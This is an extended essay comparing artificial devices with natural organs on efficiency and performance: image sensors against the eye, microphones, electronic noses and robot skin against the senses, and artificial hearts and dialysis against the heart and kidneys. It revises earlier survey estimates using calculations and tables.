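Most cameras now use CMOS chips, which have an amplifier at every pixel. Scientific versions from the 2020s register more than 80% of photons at the best wavelengths, with noise of around 0.3 electrons, which is low enough to count photons one by one. They give a clearer signal than a 10% efficient eye at practically any light level. For a fair comparison, the camera would need a lens as wide as the pupil and an exposure of 0.2 seconds, and it would probably still do better than the eye.

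In a single-photon avalanche diode, one photon sets off a burst of current in the pixel, much as one photon sets off a large response in a rod. In 2025 Canon announced a sensor of this type with about two million pixels and a dynamic range of 156 decibels. The brightest light it can record is therefore nearly 8 orders of magnitude brighter than the faintest, since 20 decibels make one order of magnitude for image sensors.

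Dynamic range is hard to compare because the eye's range depends on how long it has to adjust. The eye covers roughly 4 orders of magnitude within one view and 9 or 10 between starlight and bright sunlight, but adapting to the dark takes half an hour. Good negative film covers about 3 to 4 orders of magnitude in one picture, so film was already close to the eye's range within a single view.

Event sensors record changes instead of pictures. Each pixel sends a signal only when the light on it brightens or dims by a set proportion, and it can do so within a fraction of a millisecond. Many cells in the retina also respond mainly to change. The French company Prophesee says its GenX320 event sensor can run on as little as 36 microwatts. But the sensor has only about 100,000 pixels, a tenth of the number of fibres in the optic nerve.

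### Skorka and Joseph's gap

In *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, Skorka and Joseph (2011) compared 24 image sensors with the eye on power consumption, field of view, resolution in space and time, and several properties of signal and noise. They took the figures for the eye from earlier experiments on volunteers and cadavers, and assumed each sensor had a perfect lens. They scored each camera by how far it fell short of the eye on its worst measure.

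By this method, the cameras were between 1.6 and 4.5 orders of magnitude behind the eye, usually because of their dynamic range or their dark limit, the faintest light at which the device still works. Skorka and Joseph thought the cameras might be behind because most chips were flat, while the retina has several layers of cells, and they suggested stacking circuits vertically. Sony began selling stacked phone sensors the following year, and they are now common.

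Christiano used their data in his survey but multiplied the measures together. He chose a 2003 CCD from the chipmaker Atmel as the most balanced camera. It used about 1 OOM more power than the eye and was about 1 OOM worse on speed and 2 OOM worse on precision. Multiplying these gaps puts it 4 to 5 OOM behind the eye. Most of the other cameras were about 6 OOM behind. He thought this overstated the eye's advantage, so he lowered the estimate to 3 or 4 OOM and settled on about 3 as his best guess for photodetectors in general. By Skorka and Joseph's rule, the Atmel chip's gap would be about 2 OOM.

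Christiano's reason for multiplying was that most of these properties trade off against power. This holds quite well for resolution and speed, because a chip that reads twice as many pixels a second uses roughly twice the power. It doesn't hold for the dark limit, which depends mostly on the lens, the exposure time and the noise in each pixel, so a hundred times more power would not let a chip work in light a hundred times fainter.

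Multiplying also overstates what the eye can do, because the eye doesn't reach its best resolution, speed and sensitivity at the same time. Its resolution is finest at the centre of the view, where there are no rods, so a person who looks straight at a faint star loses sight of it. It sees rapid flicker only in bright light. In the dark it sums the light from many rods over 0.2 seconds, which reduces both detail and speed. Christiano suspected this, noting that the eye probably loses resolution well before it reaches the dark limit in Skorka and Joseph's comparison.

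Some measures also overlap. A noisy pixel has a worse dark limit, which narrows its dynamic range, so the product counts the noise twice. The product also grows with the number of measures, so a camera that is three times worse than the eye on each of six measures comes out 729 times worse.

### The same comparison with a newer sensor

The main camera of a 2025 phone is a reasonable test. Sony's LYT-828, for instance, is a 50-megapixel chip with a dynamic range of just over 100 decibels, though it needs more than one exposure to reach this. The table assumes a typical phone lens and a power use of about 300 milliwatts, a rough figure for chips of this size. The retina would use about 11 milliwatts, estimated from a weight of about a third of a gram and an oxygen use of 0.1 millilitres per gram per minute.

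| Measure | Human eye | Phone camera, 2025 | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in one view | about 1 million | 50 million | camera, 50 times |
| Dynamic range in one view | about 4 OOM | about 5 OOM | camera, 10 times |
| Speed | flicker up to about 60 a second | 30–60 pictures a second | about equal |
| Field of view | 160° by 135° | 70° by 55° | eye, 5 times by area |
| Photons registered from a dim scene while filming | 6 | 1 | eye, 6 times |
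| Power | 11 mW | 300 mW | eye, 27 times |

The dim-light row combines aperture, exposure time and the share of photons detected. The eye's pupil opens to about 7 mm, compared with 4 mm for the phone's lens, and the eye collects light for six times as long as one frame of video. But the phone detects three times as large a share of the photons. For a still picture, the phone can hold its shutter open for several seconds and record far more than a person can see.

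On its worst measure, power, the phone camera is about 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) behind the eye. Multiplying the eye's leads on the three measures where it is ahead gives a factor of about 800, or 2.9 OOM, which is very close to Christiano's 3. Including the phone's leads in points and dynamic range reduces that factor to less than 2, which is a tie. Multiplying the measures is not much use when the result changes by almost 3 OOM depending on which ones are included. Describing current cameras as between tied with the eye and 1.4 OOM behind it seems better than describing them as 3 OOM behind.

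Even the gap in power may be smaller than it looks. The phone uses about 6 nanowatts per pixel, and the retina uses about 11 per nerve fibre. But the retina also processes the image before sending it on, while a phone does most of that processing on another chip. The table excludes that chip and the visual areas of the brain.

Christiano's estimate for manufacturing has similar problems. He estimated that making a phone camera takes about 6 OOM more energy than making an eye, and he converted a price of $15 into 600 kilowatt-hours. At his rate of $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, $15 buys only 300. He then added 1 OOM because the eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells and the phone had 10 million pixels. Counting the eye's nerve fibres instead gives the phone ten times as many points as the eye. With both corrections, the gap shrinks to just under 4 OOM. As with solar panels, price probably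 overstates the energy used in manufacturing, so the true gap may be nearer 3.

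## How do artificial hearing, smell and touch compare with the natural senses?

Microphones now match the ear on most measures, though only fairly large ones detect sounds as faint as a person can hear. Laboratory instruments detect some chemicals at concentrations as low as the more credible thresholds reported for dogs, but dogs are still better at finding the source of a smell outdoors. Robot fingertips with cameras inside them detect finer detail than a still finger can feel, but no robot has skin that both repairs itself and has touch sensors as dense as ours over its whole body.

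### The quietest sound

A person with good hearing can just detect a tone of 1 to 4 kilohertz (kHz) at a pressure of 20 micropascals, about a five-billionth of atmospheric pressure. Acousticians call this level 0 decibels (dB). For sound, 10 dB is a factor of ten in energy and 20 dB a factor of ten in pressure. At 0 dB the eardrum moves about one picometre, a hundredth of the diameter of a hydrogen atom, according to Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025), in *How Exceptional Is the Ear?*

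Sound shakes the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue in the inner ear that carries the hair cells, which turn movement into nerve signals. At the threshold of hearing, the membrane moves about 0.1 nanometres. Heat alone jiggles the bristles of a frog's or turtle's hair cell by 3 to 4 nanometres, some 30 times as much. Biologists measured this in cells without the structures that normally lie on top, so the bristles in a living human ear may jiggle less. The ear also has about 10,000 hair cells and adds up a faint sound over roughly 0.2 seconds, or 200 cycles of a 1 kHz tone, so much of the random movement averages out.

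Bergevin and colleagues calculate that a threshold tone delivers about 10^-17 joules to the eardrum in that time, some 2,000 times the thermal energy of a single molecule. *The physics of hearing* (2014) gives a figure of only a few tens of times the thermal energy, based on experiments from the 1930s and 1940s. By either figure, the ear works fairly close to the limit set by heat. The faintest visible flash delivers 2 to 6 × 10^-17 joules to the cornea, so the ear needs less energy than the eye.

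The ear also uses energy to amplify sound. Some of its hair cells push in time with the vibration and boost it more than a hundredfold. In *Amplification through local critical behavior in the mammalian cochlea*, Alonso, Gianoli and colleagues (2025) kept a piece of the inner ear working outside the body. They found that each stretch of it amplifies locally and operates close to the point where it would start vibrating by itself.

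An amplifier improves sensitivity only if it raises the signal more than the noise, and researchers still disagree about whether the ear's amplifier does this. *The Noise Within* (2023) argues from a mathematical model that it can. In the model, a sound wave grows along a stretch of a membrane in the inner ear and then quickly dies away, which strengthens the signal more than the noise that arises along the way.

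### A century and a half of microphones

Telephones used carbon microphones from about 1878, but listeners today would consider their internal noise high, according to Acoustics Today (2019). The condenser microphone has a thin diaphragm close to a metal plate, and sound changes the capacitance between them. Inventors proposed it in 1881, but its signal was too weak to be much use without an amplifier. In 1917, E. C. Wente published the design behind most later studio models, according to *Condenser and Carbon Microphones*.

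Heat limits microphones too. The film of air behind the diaphragm damps its movement, and the random motion of that air creates noise:

noise pressure² = 4 × k × T × R × bandwidth

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and R the resistance of the air film. The Danish company Brüel & Kjær cut R about fortyfold in a one-inch microphone of the 1980s, which lowered the noise by 16 dB. The diaphragm then resonated at 7 kHz, and a filter in the amplifier corrected for this. Brüel & Kjær's *Condenser Microphone Type 4179* gives the microphone's total noise across all audible frequencies as −2.5 dBA, with each frequency weighted by how well people hear it.

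Comparing a microphone's total noise in dBA with the 0 dB threshold of hearing makes the microphone look worse than it is, because the threshold is for a single tone and the ear ignores most noise at other frequencies. In a third-octave band around 1 kHz, the 4179's noise is only −16 dB (about 3 micropascals), 13.5 dB below its total. The table assumes the same 13.5 dB difference for the silicon microphones in phones, which is a rough guess.

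| | Total noise | Noise near 1 kHz | Loudest sound | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ear | | 0 dB (threshold) | about 120 dB | 120 dB |
| Ordinary phone microphone | 30 dBA | about 16 dB | 130 dB | 114 dB |
| Very good phone microphone | 22 dBA | about 8 dB | 128 dB | 120 dB |
| Brüel & Kjær 4179 | −2.5 dBA | −16 dB | 102 dB | 118 dB |

The figures for phone microphones come from *Exploring Microphone Technologies for Digital Auscultation Devices* and *Acoustically semitransparent nanofibrous meshes appraised by high signal-to-noise-ratio MEMS microphones*. A person can therefore hear sounds with as little as about 1/40 the energy of the faintest sound an ordinary phone can pick out of its own noise, while the 4179 detects tones a person cannot hear. Brüel & Kjær's comparison implies that earlier one-inch laboratory microphones had about 10 dBA of noise, or roughly −3 dB near 1 kHz,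 so microphones probably matched the ear's sensitivity some time before the 4179 appeared.

The four have nearly the same dynamic range. The ear reaches 120 dB partly by reducing its gain for loud sounds, and a single nerve fibre covers only 20 to 60 dB. A microphone covers its whole range without adjusting its gain.

Small microphones remain noisy. Obo, Tsuchiya and colleagues surveyed 847 miniature models on sale and found that most had self-noise near 30 dBA and very few were below 20 (*Self-Noise Reduction for Capacitive Sensors via Photoelectric DC Servo*, 2026). In one common type, most of the noise comes from a resistor that holds the amplifier's input at a steady voltage. Smaller capsules have less capacitance, which increases the total noise power. The team replaced the resistor with a light-sensitive element that passes a tiny current, and reached 11 dBA. They measured this with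 a capacitor in place of the capsule, and a recording with a real capsule confirmed the improvement only qualitatively.

The inner ear still uses less power than most microphones. *A Low-Power Wide-Dynamic-Range Analog VLSI Cochlea* (1998) estimates that it runs on a few tens of microwatts, and describes a chip that imitated it using 500 microwatts, over a loudness range of only 60 dB. According to *The Evolution of Integrated Interfaces for MEMS Microphones*, the circuits that read out phone microphones use hundreds of microwatts. That is about ten times as much as the ear uses, and a microphone doesn't sort sound by frequency. By 2016 a group in Zurich had built a pair of electronic cochleas, each with 64 frequency channels, that together used 55 microwatts. This matches the ear's power use, but over a much narrower range of loudness.

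### Locating a sound

A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness by listening to it. In experiments, trained owls usually turn their heads to within a degree or two of a sound. An owl's ears are about 5 cm apart, so a sound one degree to the side reaches one ear only about 2.5 microseconds before the other:

delay = distance between the ears × sin(angle) / speed of sound

The owl's nerve fibres can fire in time with sound waves of up to about 10 kHz, whereas in most animals this ability fades above a few kHz. The owl's ears also sit at different heights, which helps it judge the height of a sound's source.

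Bats locate objects by the echoes of their own calls. The echo from an insect one centimetre farther away arrives about 58 microseconds later, and bats in laboratory tests notice differences of about that size.

An engineer can use more microphones than an owl has ears and put them farther apart. With two microphones a metre apart, a sound one degree to the side reaches one of them 51 microseconds earlier, 20 times the delay between an owl's ears. A large array should therefore locate a single clear source at least as precisely as an owl. But an array as small as an owl's head lacks this advantage, and echoes and competing noises make locating a sound much harder for both. No published test seems to have compared an owl with an array of its size.

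### How sensitive is a dog's nose?

The number of molecules that reach the nose limits the sense of smell. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, so one part per trillion of an odorant is still 25 billion molecules per litre.

Experiments disagree enormously about how faint a smell dogs can detect. *Odor impact of volatiles emitted from marijuana, cocaine, heroin* lists two studies of butyric acid, which smells of rancid butter, with thresholds that differ by a factor of 2.5 trillion. In the first, by Neuhaus, dogs chose between three odour ports and found sugar behind the correct one. In the second, Ashton, Eayrs and Moulton put solutions on the floor and had the dogs sit when they smelled the acid.

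| Odorant | Detector | Threshold in air | Molecules per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butyric acid | Dogs, Neuhaus | 0.0000015 ppt | 36,000 |
| Butyric acid | People | 3,900 ppt | 10^14 |
| Butyric acid | Dogs, Ashton and colleagues | 3.7 million ppt | 9 × 10^16 |
| Amyl acetate (banana smell) | Dogs, best result | about 1 ppt | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Two mould odours | Most sensitive mice | 1 ppt | 2.5 × 10^10 |

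By these figures, dogs are either 2.7 billion times as sensitive to butyric acid as people or 900 times less sensitive. Differences in training, statistics and how the odour was presented explain some of the variation. Most studies of amyl acetate used between two and ten dogs.

Hagemann, Volk and colleagues (2026), in *Canine “Sniffin’ Sticks” enable behavioural olfactometry to complement neurological examination in dogs*, tested 80 healthy pet dogs without any training. An examiner held felt-tip pens containing eugenol, the main smell of cloves, in front of each blindfolded dog's nose. Each pen was ten times stronger than the one before. The dogs first reacted, for instance by sniffing or pulling away, at an average of about 84 parts per quadrillion (ppq), or 0.084 ppt. Hagemann and colleagues note that this is five to seven orders of magnitude below the human thresholds in other studies.

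That comparison is unreliable because 84 ppq is the concentration in the pen's liquid, while human thresholds are usually measured in air. Between 34% and 58% of the dogs, depending on the trial and scorer, reacted to the first and weakest pen. The examiner used blank pens only before the series began, so a dog that reacted late to being presented with pens would count as extraordinarily sensitive.

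The chemistry also raises doubts. Eugenol evaporates slowly, and if it leaves the solvent in proportion to its concentration, the air above the weakest pen would hold only about 3,500 eugenol molecules per litre. The researchers took care to avoid contamination, but a trace of eugenol on the outside of a pen could easily add more than that to the air.

In *Scent Detection Threshold of Trained Dogs to Eucalyptus Hydrolat* (Turunen, Paavilainen and colleagues, 2024), trained dogs picked out diluted eucalyptus water. Hagemann and colleagues cite the result as a sensitivity to eucalyptol of about 10^-21. A millilitre at that dilution would contain at most a few dozen eucalyptol molecules, nearly all of which would stay in the liquid, so the dogs were probably responding to something else.

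The gap between dogs and people is smaller in experiments that tested them directly against each other. Dogs were about 300 times as sensitive as people to amyl acetate and 1,000 to 10,000 times as sensitive to α-ionone, which smells of violets. A threshold of around 1 ppt for the odours an animal detects best seems a reasonable benchmark for instruments.

### Electronic noses and mass spectrometers

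In 1982 Krishna Persaud and George Dodd, at the University of Warwick, built the first electronic nose. It had three gas sensors made of heated metal oxide, whose electrical resistance changes when a gas reacts at the surface. Each sensor responded to many chemicals, but in different proportions, so the pattern across all three could distinguish odours that no single sensor could identify. Natural noses work similarly but have far more kinds of receptor, about 400 in people and 800 in dogs.

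The sensors in electronic noses usually detect gases at parts per million, and the better ones at parts per billion. The best electronic noses are therefore at least 1,000 times less sensitive than a dog, which can detect 1 part per trillion. Their sensors also drift as they age, and humidity changes their readings. In 2022, researchers showed that they could partly identify the gases in a widely used test dataset from readings taken before any gas had reached the sensors. This was possible because the original experimenters had recorded the gases in separate blocks, and the sensors had drifted between them.

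Electronic noses have become much faster. In 2024, a group that included Michael Schmuker of the University of Hertfordshire reported that a small electronic nose could follow odours that switched up to 60 times a second, about as fast as mice can. This speed is useful outdoors, where wind breaks a smell into brief puffs whose timing gives clues to its source.

A mass spectrometer gives molecules an electric charge and sorts them by mass. By the late 1990s, instruments that sampled air directly could measure many vapours at levels of parts per trillion. In 2013 chemists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States detected the explosive RDX in air at below 25 parts per quadrillion, or one-fortieth of a part per trillion. They let charged particles mix with the air for a few seconds, long enough for nearly all the RDX to pick up a charge.

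So instruments can beat dogs at detecting a single known chemical, at least in some cases. Searching open air is harder. A dog doesn't need a list of the molecules it is looking for, it ignores the smells of fuel, food and people, and it follows the scent to its source. A mass spectrometer that sensitive is heavy, and someone has to bring it to the air sample or the sample to it. *Canine Olfactory Thresholds to Amyl Acetate in a Biomedical Detection Scenario* (2019) still described dogs as generally thought superior to man-made sensors. That still seems true for searches, although dogs tire, need a handler and can pick up unintended cues from the handler.

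### What a finger can feel

A finger at rest feels quite coarsely. Its touch receptors lie roughly 0.7 mm below the surface, and the skin in between blurs the pattern of pressure. For parallel ridges pressed into a uniform elastic material, physics gives:

share of the pressure pattern that remains = (1 + q) × e^(−q), where q = 2π × depth / ridge spacing

At a depth of 0.7 mm, 35% of the pattern remains for ridges 2 mm apart, 7% for ridges 1 mm apart and about 0.15% for ridges 0.5 mm apart. This fits experiments in which people can just make out ridges about 1 mm apart.

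A moving finger does far better. In 2013 Lisa Skedung and her colleagues in Stockholm found that volunteers could distinguish a smooth plastic surface from one with wrinkles 760 nanometres apart and only 13 nanometres high. The wrinkles change how the skin grips and slips, and receptors detect the resulting vibrations and stretching, though nobody can feel the individual wrinkles.

It is still unclear which of these signals matters most. Derkaloustian, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Frictional instabilities as an alternative to friction coefficient in fine touch perception*, emphasise brief changes in sliding rather than average friction. *The spatial profile of skin indentation shapes tactile perception across stimulus frequencies* instead points to differences in how much the skin deforms around widely spaced receptors.

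Receptors are also unevenly spread. About 240 nerve fibres for touch serve each square centimetre of the fingertip, compared with about 60 on the palm. The whole skin has roughly 230,000, an average of about 13 per square centimetre.

### Robot skin

In 1982 Daniel Hillis, then a student at MIT, built a touch sensor that matched the fingertip's density of sensing points, with 256 in an area about the size of a fingertip. It could tell nuts, bolts and washers apart.

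In 2009 Micah Johnson and Edward Adelson, also at MIT, put a camera behind a block of clear gel with a thin reflective coating. When an object presses into the gel, the camera photographs the dents under coloured lights, and software calculates their shape. This avoids the blurring described above because the camera photographs the dented surface directly instead of sensing it from below.

| Skin | Finest detail when still | Area covered |
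|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1 mm at the fingertip | whole body |
| Hillis's sensor (1982) | under 1 mm | one fingertip |
| H-1 humanoid, Munich (2019) | a few centimetres | much of the body, with 1,260 cells |
| Digit 360, Meta (2024) | 0.007 mm | one fingertip |
| F-TAC Hand, Beijing (2025) | 0.1 mm | 70% of the palm side of a hand |

The finest robot fingertips can now resolve details more than 100 times smaller than a still human fingertip can. A fingertip camera that takes 30 to 60 pictures a second misses the fast vibrations that a sliding finger uses, but the Digit 360 fingertip also has vibration sensors that respond up to 10 kHz, about ten times as high as skin does. The atomic force microscope, which laboratories have had since the 1980s, is better for measuring 13-nanometre wrinkles. It drags a sharp tip across a surface and can detect single atoms.

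The F-TAC Hand makes the gap in the area covered look smaller than it did a few years ago. But a camera needs space behind the gel, and a finger has more room for that than a thin, bending skin. The H-1 humanoid's skin covers far more of the body but has only about one cell for every 180 touch fibres in human skin.

Durability is probably the larger problem. Soft gel scratches and tears with use, and the software may need recalibrating when the gel is replaced. In 2024 researchers at New York University and their collaborators introduced AnySkin, a magnetic skin that a user can swap in seconds with little loss of the robot's learned skills. Human skin replaces its outer layer in about a month, heals most cuts and keeps working throughout.

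### One measure or the whole ability

Of the three senses, hearing is the one machines come closest to matching overall. Laboratory microphones reached the ear's sensitivity decades ago, phone microphones match its range, and chips can sort sound by frequency using no more power than the ear. No single device yet does all of this in a space as small as the inner ear, about 100 cubic millimetres.

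Machines have matched the natural sense of smell only in sensitivity to particular chemicals, and the instruments that do so are the least like a nose. They are still worse than dogs at the scent work people keep dogs for. Artificial touch matched natural touch in the density of sensing points in 1982, and camera-based fingertips have matched it in fine detail, but only over small areas. A robot hand with good sensors may soon sense an object's shape as well as a person does, but how well it can use that information depends on its dexterity.

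## How do artificial hearts and kidneys compare with the natural organs?

The newest artificial heart uses about as much energy as a natural one, but its longest reported run in a patient is 105 days. Dialysis machines can keep people alive for decades, but they do about a tenth of the filtering that healthy kidneys do and use 10 to 25 times as much energy.

### The power of a heart

The useful power of a pump is the pressure it adds multiplied by the flow. At rest, the left side of the heart pushes about 5 litres of blood a minute into the arteries at an average pressure of 93 millimetres of mercury, or 12,400 pascals:

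power = 12,400 Pa × 0.000083 m³/s ≈ 1.0 W

The right side sends the same flow through the lungs at about a sixth of that pressure, which adds 0.2 watts. Doctors use the left side's power to judge failing hearts. In cardiogenic shock, when the heart suddenly pumps too little blood, a value below 0.6 watts predicts worse outcomes, according to Talapaneni, Tabraiz and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications*.

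The heart's efficiency is this power divided by the chemical energy the muscle releases using oxygen (Harms, Hansson and colleagues, 2018, *Automatic calculation of myocardial external efficiency using a single 11C-acetate PET scan*). Healthy heart muscle uses 0.10 to 0.11 millilitres of oxygen per gram each minute, according to studies reviewed in *Myocardial oxygen consumption, myocardial efficiency, and mechanical efficiency* (Pierson, Mitrev and colleagues, 2026). Each millilitre releases about 20 joules. A 140-gram left ventricle, the chamber that supplies the body, therefore uses about 4.9 watts and turns 21% of it into work. Most of the studies put healthy people between 21% and 29%, though one reports 49%. These measurements come from people, so they are better evidence than the 16% estimated earlier from rats and mice.

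The whole heart uses 8.7% of the body's resting energy, according to *Scaling of organ masses in mammals and birds*, or 7 watts in a body that uses 80. *Relating tissue/organ energy expenditure to metabolic fluxes in mouse and human* gives 176 kilocalories a day, or 8.5 watts. At 7 watts, the heart is about 17% efficient overall and could run for a day on the energy in 16 grams of fat.

Christiano's survey put artificial hearts 1 to 2 orders of magnitude behind natural ones on energy use. He assumed that a natural heart consumes 2.5 watts, which is about twice the work it does but only a third of the energy it uses. He also thought that an artificial heart drew much less than 50 watts. Even at 50 watts, it would use only seven times as much as a natural heart, which is less than one order of magnitude.

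### From compressed air to a floating rotor

In April 1969 the Houston surgeon Denton Cooley gave a dying man the first artificial heart implanted in a human. A bedside console blew air through hoses to inflate balloons inside two pumps in the man's chest. The blood flow was excellent at first, but the pumps tore apart so many red blood cells that his kidneys failed, as Bagley (2026) recounts in *With “Real Momentum,” Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter*. After 64 hours Cooley replaced the device with a donor heart, and the patient died 32 hours later.

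The Jarvik-7 of 1982 also ran on compressed air, from a unit the size of a refrigerator. The five patients who received one as a permanent heart lived for 112, 620, 488, 229 and 11 days, by the dates in Masarone, Gravino and colleagues (2025), *The Total Artificial Heart*. The unit's power use is uncertain, but a compressor and vacuum pump of that size would typically draw several hundred watts, which would make the Jarvik-7 roughly two orders of magnitude less efficient than a heart.

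Its descendant, the SynCardia, now has a portable driver, and about 2,000 people have received a version of it. In the main trial, 79% of patients with the device survived until a transplant, compared with 46% of a control group. Long-term results are much worse. Masarone and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 299 patients, of whom 42% were alive after a year, and a single hospital's series of 196, of whom 34% were. About a fifth of the devices malfunctioned.

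Most later designers gave up imitating the heartbeat. "We never built an airplane with flapping wings," the surgeon William Cohn told Bagley. Cohn's group first tried replacing the hearts of 68 large animals with two spinning pumps each, one for the body and one for the lungs. Only 30 of the animals lived longer than a week. The main difficulty was that small clots, which form routinely in veins, could jam the pump on the right side. Balancing the two flows was surprisingly less of a problem, because such a pump moves more blood when more arrives, much as a heart does.

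The BiVACOR artificial heart, invented by the Australian engineer Daniel Timms, has one moving part, a spinning disc suspended by magnets. Vanes on one side of the disc pump blood to the body, and vanes on the other pump it to the lungs. The right-hand side lets clots through. In 2024 five Americans were given the device, and all five later received donor hearts, according to its maker, also called BiVACOR. The first waited eight days for a donor heart, and the others waited up to about a month. An Australian man then lived with the device for 105 days, partly at home.

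Two later patients in Australia died of bleeding in the brain several weeks after surgery. An independent review attributed the deaths to the management of blood pressure and anti-clotting drugs, not to the device. But patients need anti-clotting drugs because they have an artificial heart, so a comparison with natural hearts should count such deaths. In March 2026 the American trial was still preparing to implant 15 more devices.

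Bagley reports that BiVACOR needs roughly one watt for each litre per minute of flow. At 5 litres a minute it would therefore use about 5 watts of electricity and be 24% efficient. The figure probably comes from Cohn, the company's chief medical officer, but an older pump gives it some support. *One Thousand Dollar Assist Heart Pump for Patients from Developing Countries*, published in 2007, describes a 150-gram device that moved 9 litres a minute against 120 millimetres of mercury on 9.6 watts, an efficiency of about 25%. Blood pumps had therefore matched the heart on energy efficiency by 2007 at the latest. Counting the fuel a power station burns would halve the pumps' efficiency, but that is still close enough to the heart's to count as a match.

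The table also includes the HeartMate 3, a ventricular assist device. Surgeons leave the natural heart in place and attach the pump to its left side. The power figures for the two air-driven hearts are guesses.

| | Power used | Outside the body | Longest support reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural heart | about 7 W of food | nothing | a lifetime |
| Jarvik-7 | hundreds of watts | unit the size of a refrigerator | 620 days |
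| SynCardia, portable driver | tens of watts | about 6 kg | 1,373 days |
| HeartMate 3 (left side only) | about 4–5 W | controller and batteries | 3,617 days |
| BiVACOR | about 5 W at rest | controller and batteries | 105 days |

### Why a good pump can be a poor heart

Large waterworks pumps turn 80% or more of their shaft's work into pressure and flow, and a good electric motor wastes less than a tenth of its electricity. A pump and motor together are about four times as efficient as a heart, and engineers were building pumps nearly as efficient as today's in the early twentieth century. But an artificial heart can't be stopped to replace its seals and bearings, as a waterworks pump can, and it has to pump blood, which can clot.

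Blood pumps are less efficient partly because they are small and partly by design. Narrow gaps between the rotor and its housing would reduce leakage but shear red blood cells. BiVACOR's builders left wide gaps, so a little blood leaks around the disc and washes out places where clots could start, as Superinteressante's *Homem vive com coração de titânio durante 105 dias* explains.

Wear is the other difficulty. A rate of 100 beats a minute adds up to more than 50 million a year, and valves and membranes in beating machines eventually crack. The HeartMate II, an earlier assist device, did not beat, but its rotor turned on bearings lubricated by blood, according to *Rotary mechanical circulatory support systems*. The HeartMate 3 replaced the bearings with magnets. Talapaneni and colleagues found clots in 1.4% of these pumps, against 13.2% of the older model. However, *Hemocompatibility and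 Long‐Term Outcomes in HeartWare Versus HeartMate II Versus HeartMate 3*, which followed 327 patients, found about as much bleeding with all three pumps and attributed it to steady flow in general.

The best long-term record comes from a Turkish hospital, where Karaca, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Durable Mechanical Circulatory Support with HeartMate 3*, followed 215 patients with the HeartMate 3 pump, one of whom had used it for almost ten years. No clot formed inside any pump, and seven patients had a device failure, including blockages in the tube that carries blood to the aorta. But 14 patients had strokes, and 45 had infections where the power cable passes through the skin. An estimated 64% were alive after five years. Many were very ill when they received the pump, so not all the deaths are evidence against it.

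Removing the power cable is hard because batteries store little energy for their weight. A 5-watt pump needs about half a kilogram of lithium-ion cells to run for a day, while the heart needs 16 grams of fat. The AbioCor, an artificial heart first used in 2001, received its power through intact skin, but its internal battery lasted only half an hour. Its maker withdrew it after patients had clots and strokes.

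Artificial hearts also pump less blood at full effort. A healthy heart can raise its output up to sixfold in hard exercise, to around 30 litres a minute. The French Aeson, which European regulators approved in 2020, reaches 9 litres a minute.

Size is no longer much of an obstacle. BiVACOR weighs a little over half a kilogram, about twice as much as a natural heart. An assist pump in Chinese trials weighs 75 grams, according to 羊城晚报's *China's smallest homegrown artificial heart saves end-stage heart failure patient* (2026).

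### Dialysis and the kidney

Willem Kolff, a Dutch doctor who later worked on artificial hearts, built the first practical dialysis machine in 1943. Long-term dialysis became possible in 1960, when doctors found a way to connect patients to the machine repeatedly without using up their blood vessels.

A dialysis machine passes blood along one side of a thin membrane and clean, salty water along the other, and waste seeps across into the water. Kidneys instead filter about 180 litres of fluid out of the blood each day, then take back about 99% of it, along with most of the salt and all the sugar. Taking back the salt uses 33.5 kilocalories a day, or 1.6 watts, and 50% more on a salty diet, according to *Substrate- and Calcium-Dependent Differential Regulation of Mitochondrial Oxidative Phosphorylation and Energy Production*. These figures count only the energy from ATP, and the body burns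 more food energy than that to make the ATP.

Christiano had no figure for the kidneys' energy use, so he assumed it was proportional to their share of body mass, about half a percent, and arrived at half a watt. This was about 13 times too low, because kidneys are among the most metabolically active tissues in the body. *Scaling of organ masses in mammals and birds* reports that they make up 0.4% of the body's mass but use 8.2% of its resting energy, which comes to 6.6 watts. *Learning from the kidney* gives 440 kilocalories per kilogram a day, the same as for the heart, which comes to 6.4 watts for a pair weighing 300 grams.

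His figure for the machine is probably somewhat too high. He assumed 2 to 3 kilowatts for ten hours a week, an average of about 170 watts. Most of a machine's power goes into warming water, and heating half a litre a minute from 15 °C to 37 °C takes about 770 watts. A total of 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including water purification, therefore seems more likely. Over three four-hour sessions a week, that averages 70 to 110 watts. The table uses the range from 70 to 170 watts.

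| Per week | Two healthy kidneys | Dialysis, three sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid cleaned of small waste molecules | about 1,260 litres | about 150 litres |
| Water used | about 10 litres of urine | 360 litres, plus purification losses |
| Average power | 6.5 W of food | 70–170 W of electricity |
| Energy per litre cleaned | 3 kJ | 280–690 kJ |

Dialysis therefore uses 10 to 25 times as much energy as the kidneys (1 to 1.4 OOM). But it cleans only about 12% as much fluid, and it removes larger molecules less well because they cross the membrane slowly. Per litre cleaned, it uses 90 to 220 times as much energy (2 to 2.3 OOM). Christiano estimated 2 to 3 OOM in his text and 3 in his table. The lower end of his estimate is roughly right for the energy used per litre cleaned, but his estimate is too high for the energy used to keep a patient alive.

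Neither figure takes into account the kidneys' other work, such as releasing hormones and making glucose, which *Resting energy expenditure and kidney disease* describes. Patients on dialysis usually take drugs to replace some of the hormones.

Much of the energy gap comes from heating water rather than from filtering blood. Kidneys sit in a warm body and reuse their water, whereas most clinics warm fresh water and then discard it. Some machines recover heat from the used fluid. In a trial reported in 2016, an American group led by Victor Gura tested a wearable device that cleaned and reused a small volume of fluid, but technical faults ended the trial after seven patients.

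Christiano also estimated that a dialysis machine takes about 100,000 times as much energy to make as a kidney, but lowered this to 10,000 times because he distrusted prices in the dialysis industry. He left out the filter and tubing, which many clinics throw away after each session. If these contain half a kilogram of plastic, and each kilogram takes about 22 kilowatt-hours to make, a year's supply takes 1,700 kilowatt-hours, or about 200 watts on average, which is more than the machine itself uses.

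### Organs with no artificial rival

Christiano remarked that for many organs, a replacement 100 times less efficient than the original would be useless, so nobody invests in one. Comparisons of machines with biology leave these organs out, which makes the machines look better than they would in a complete list.

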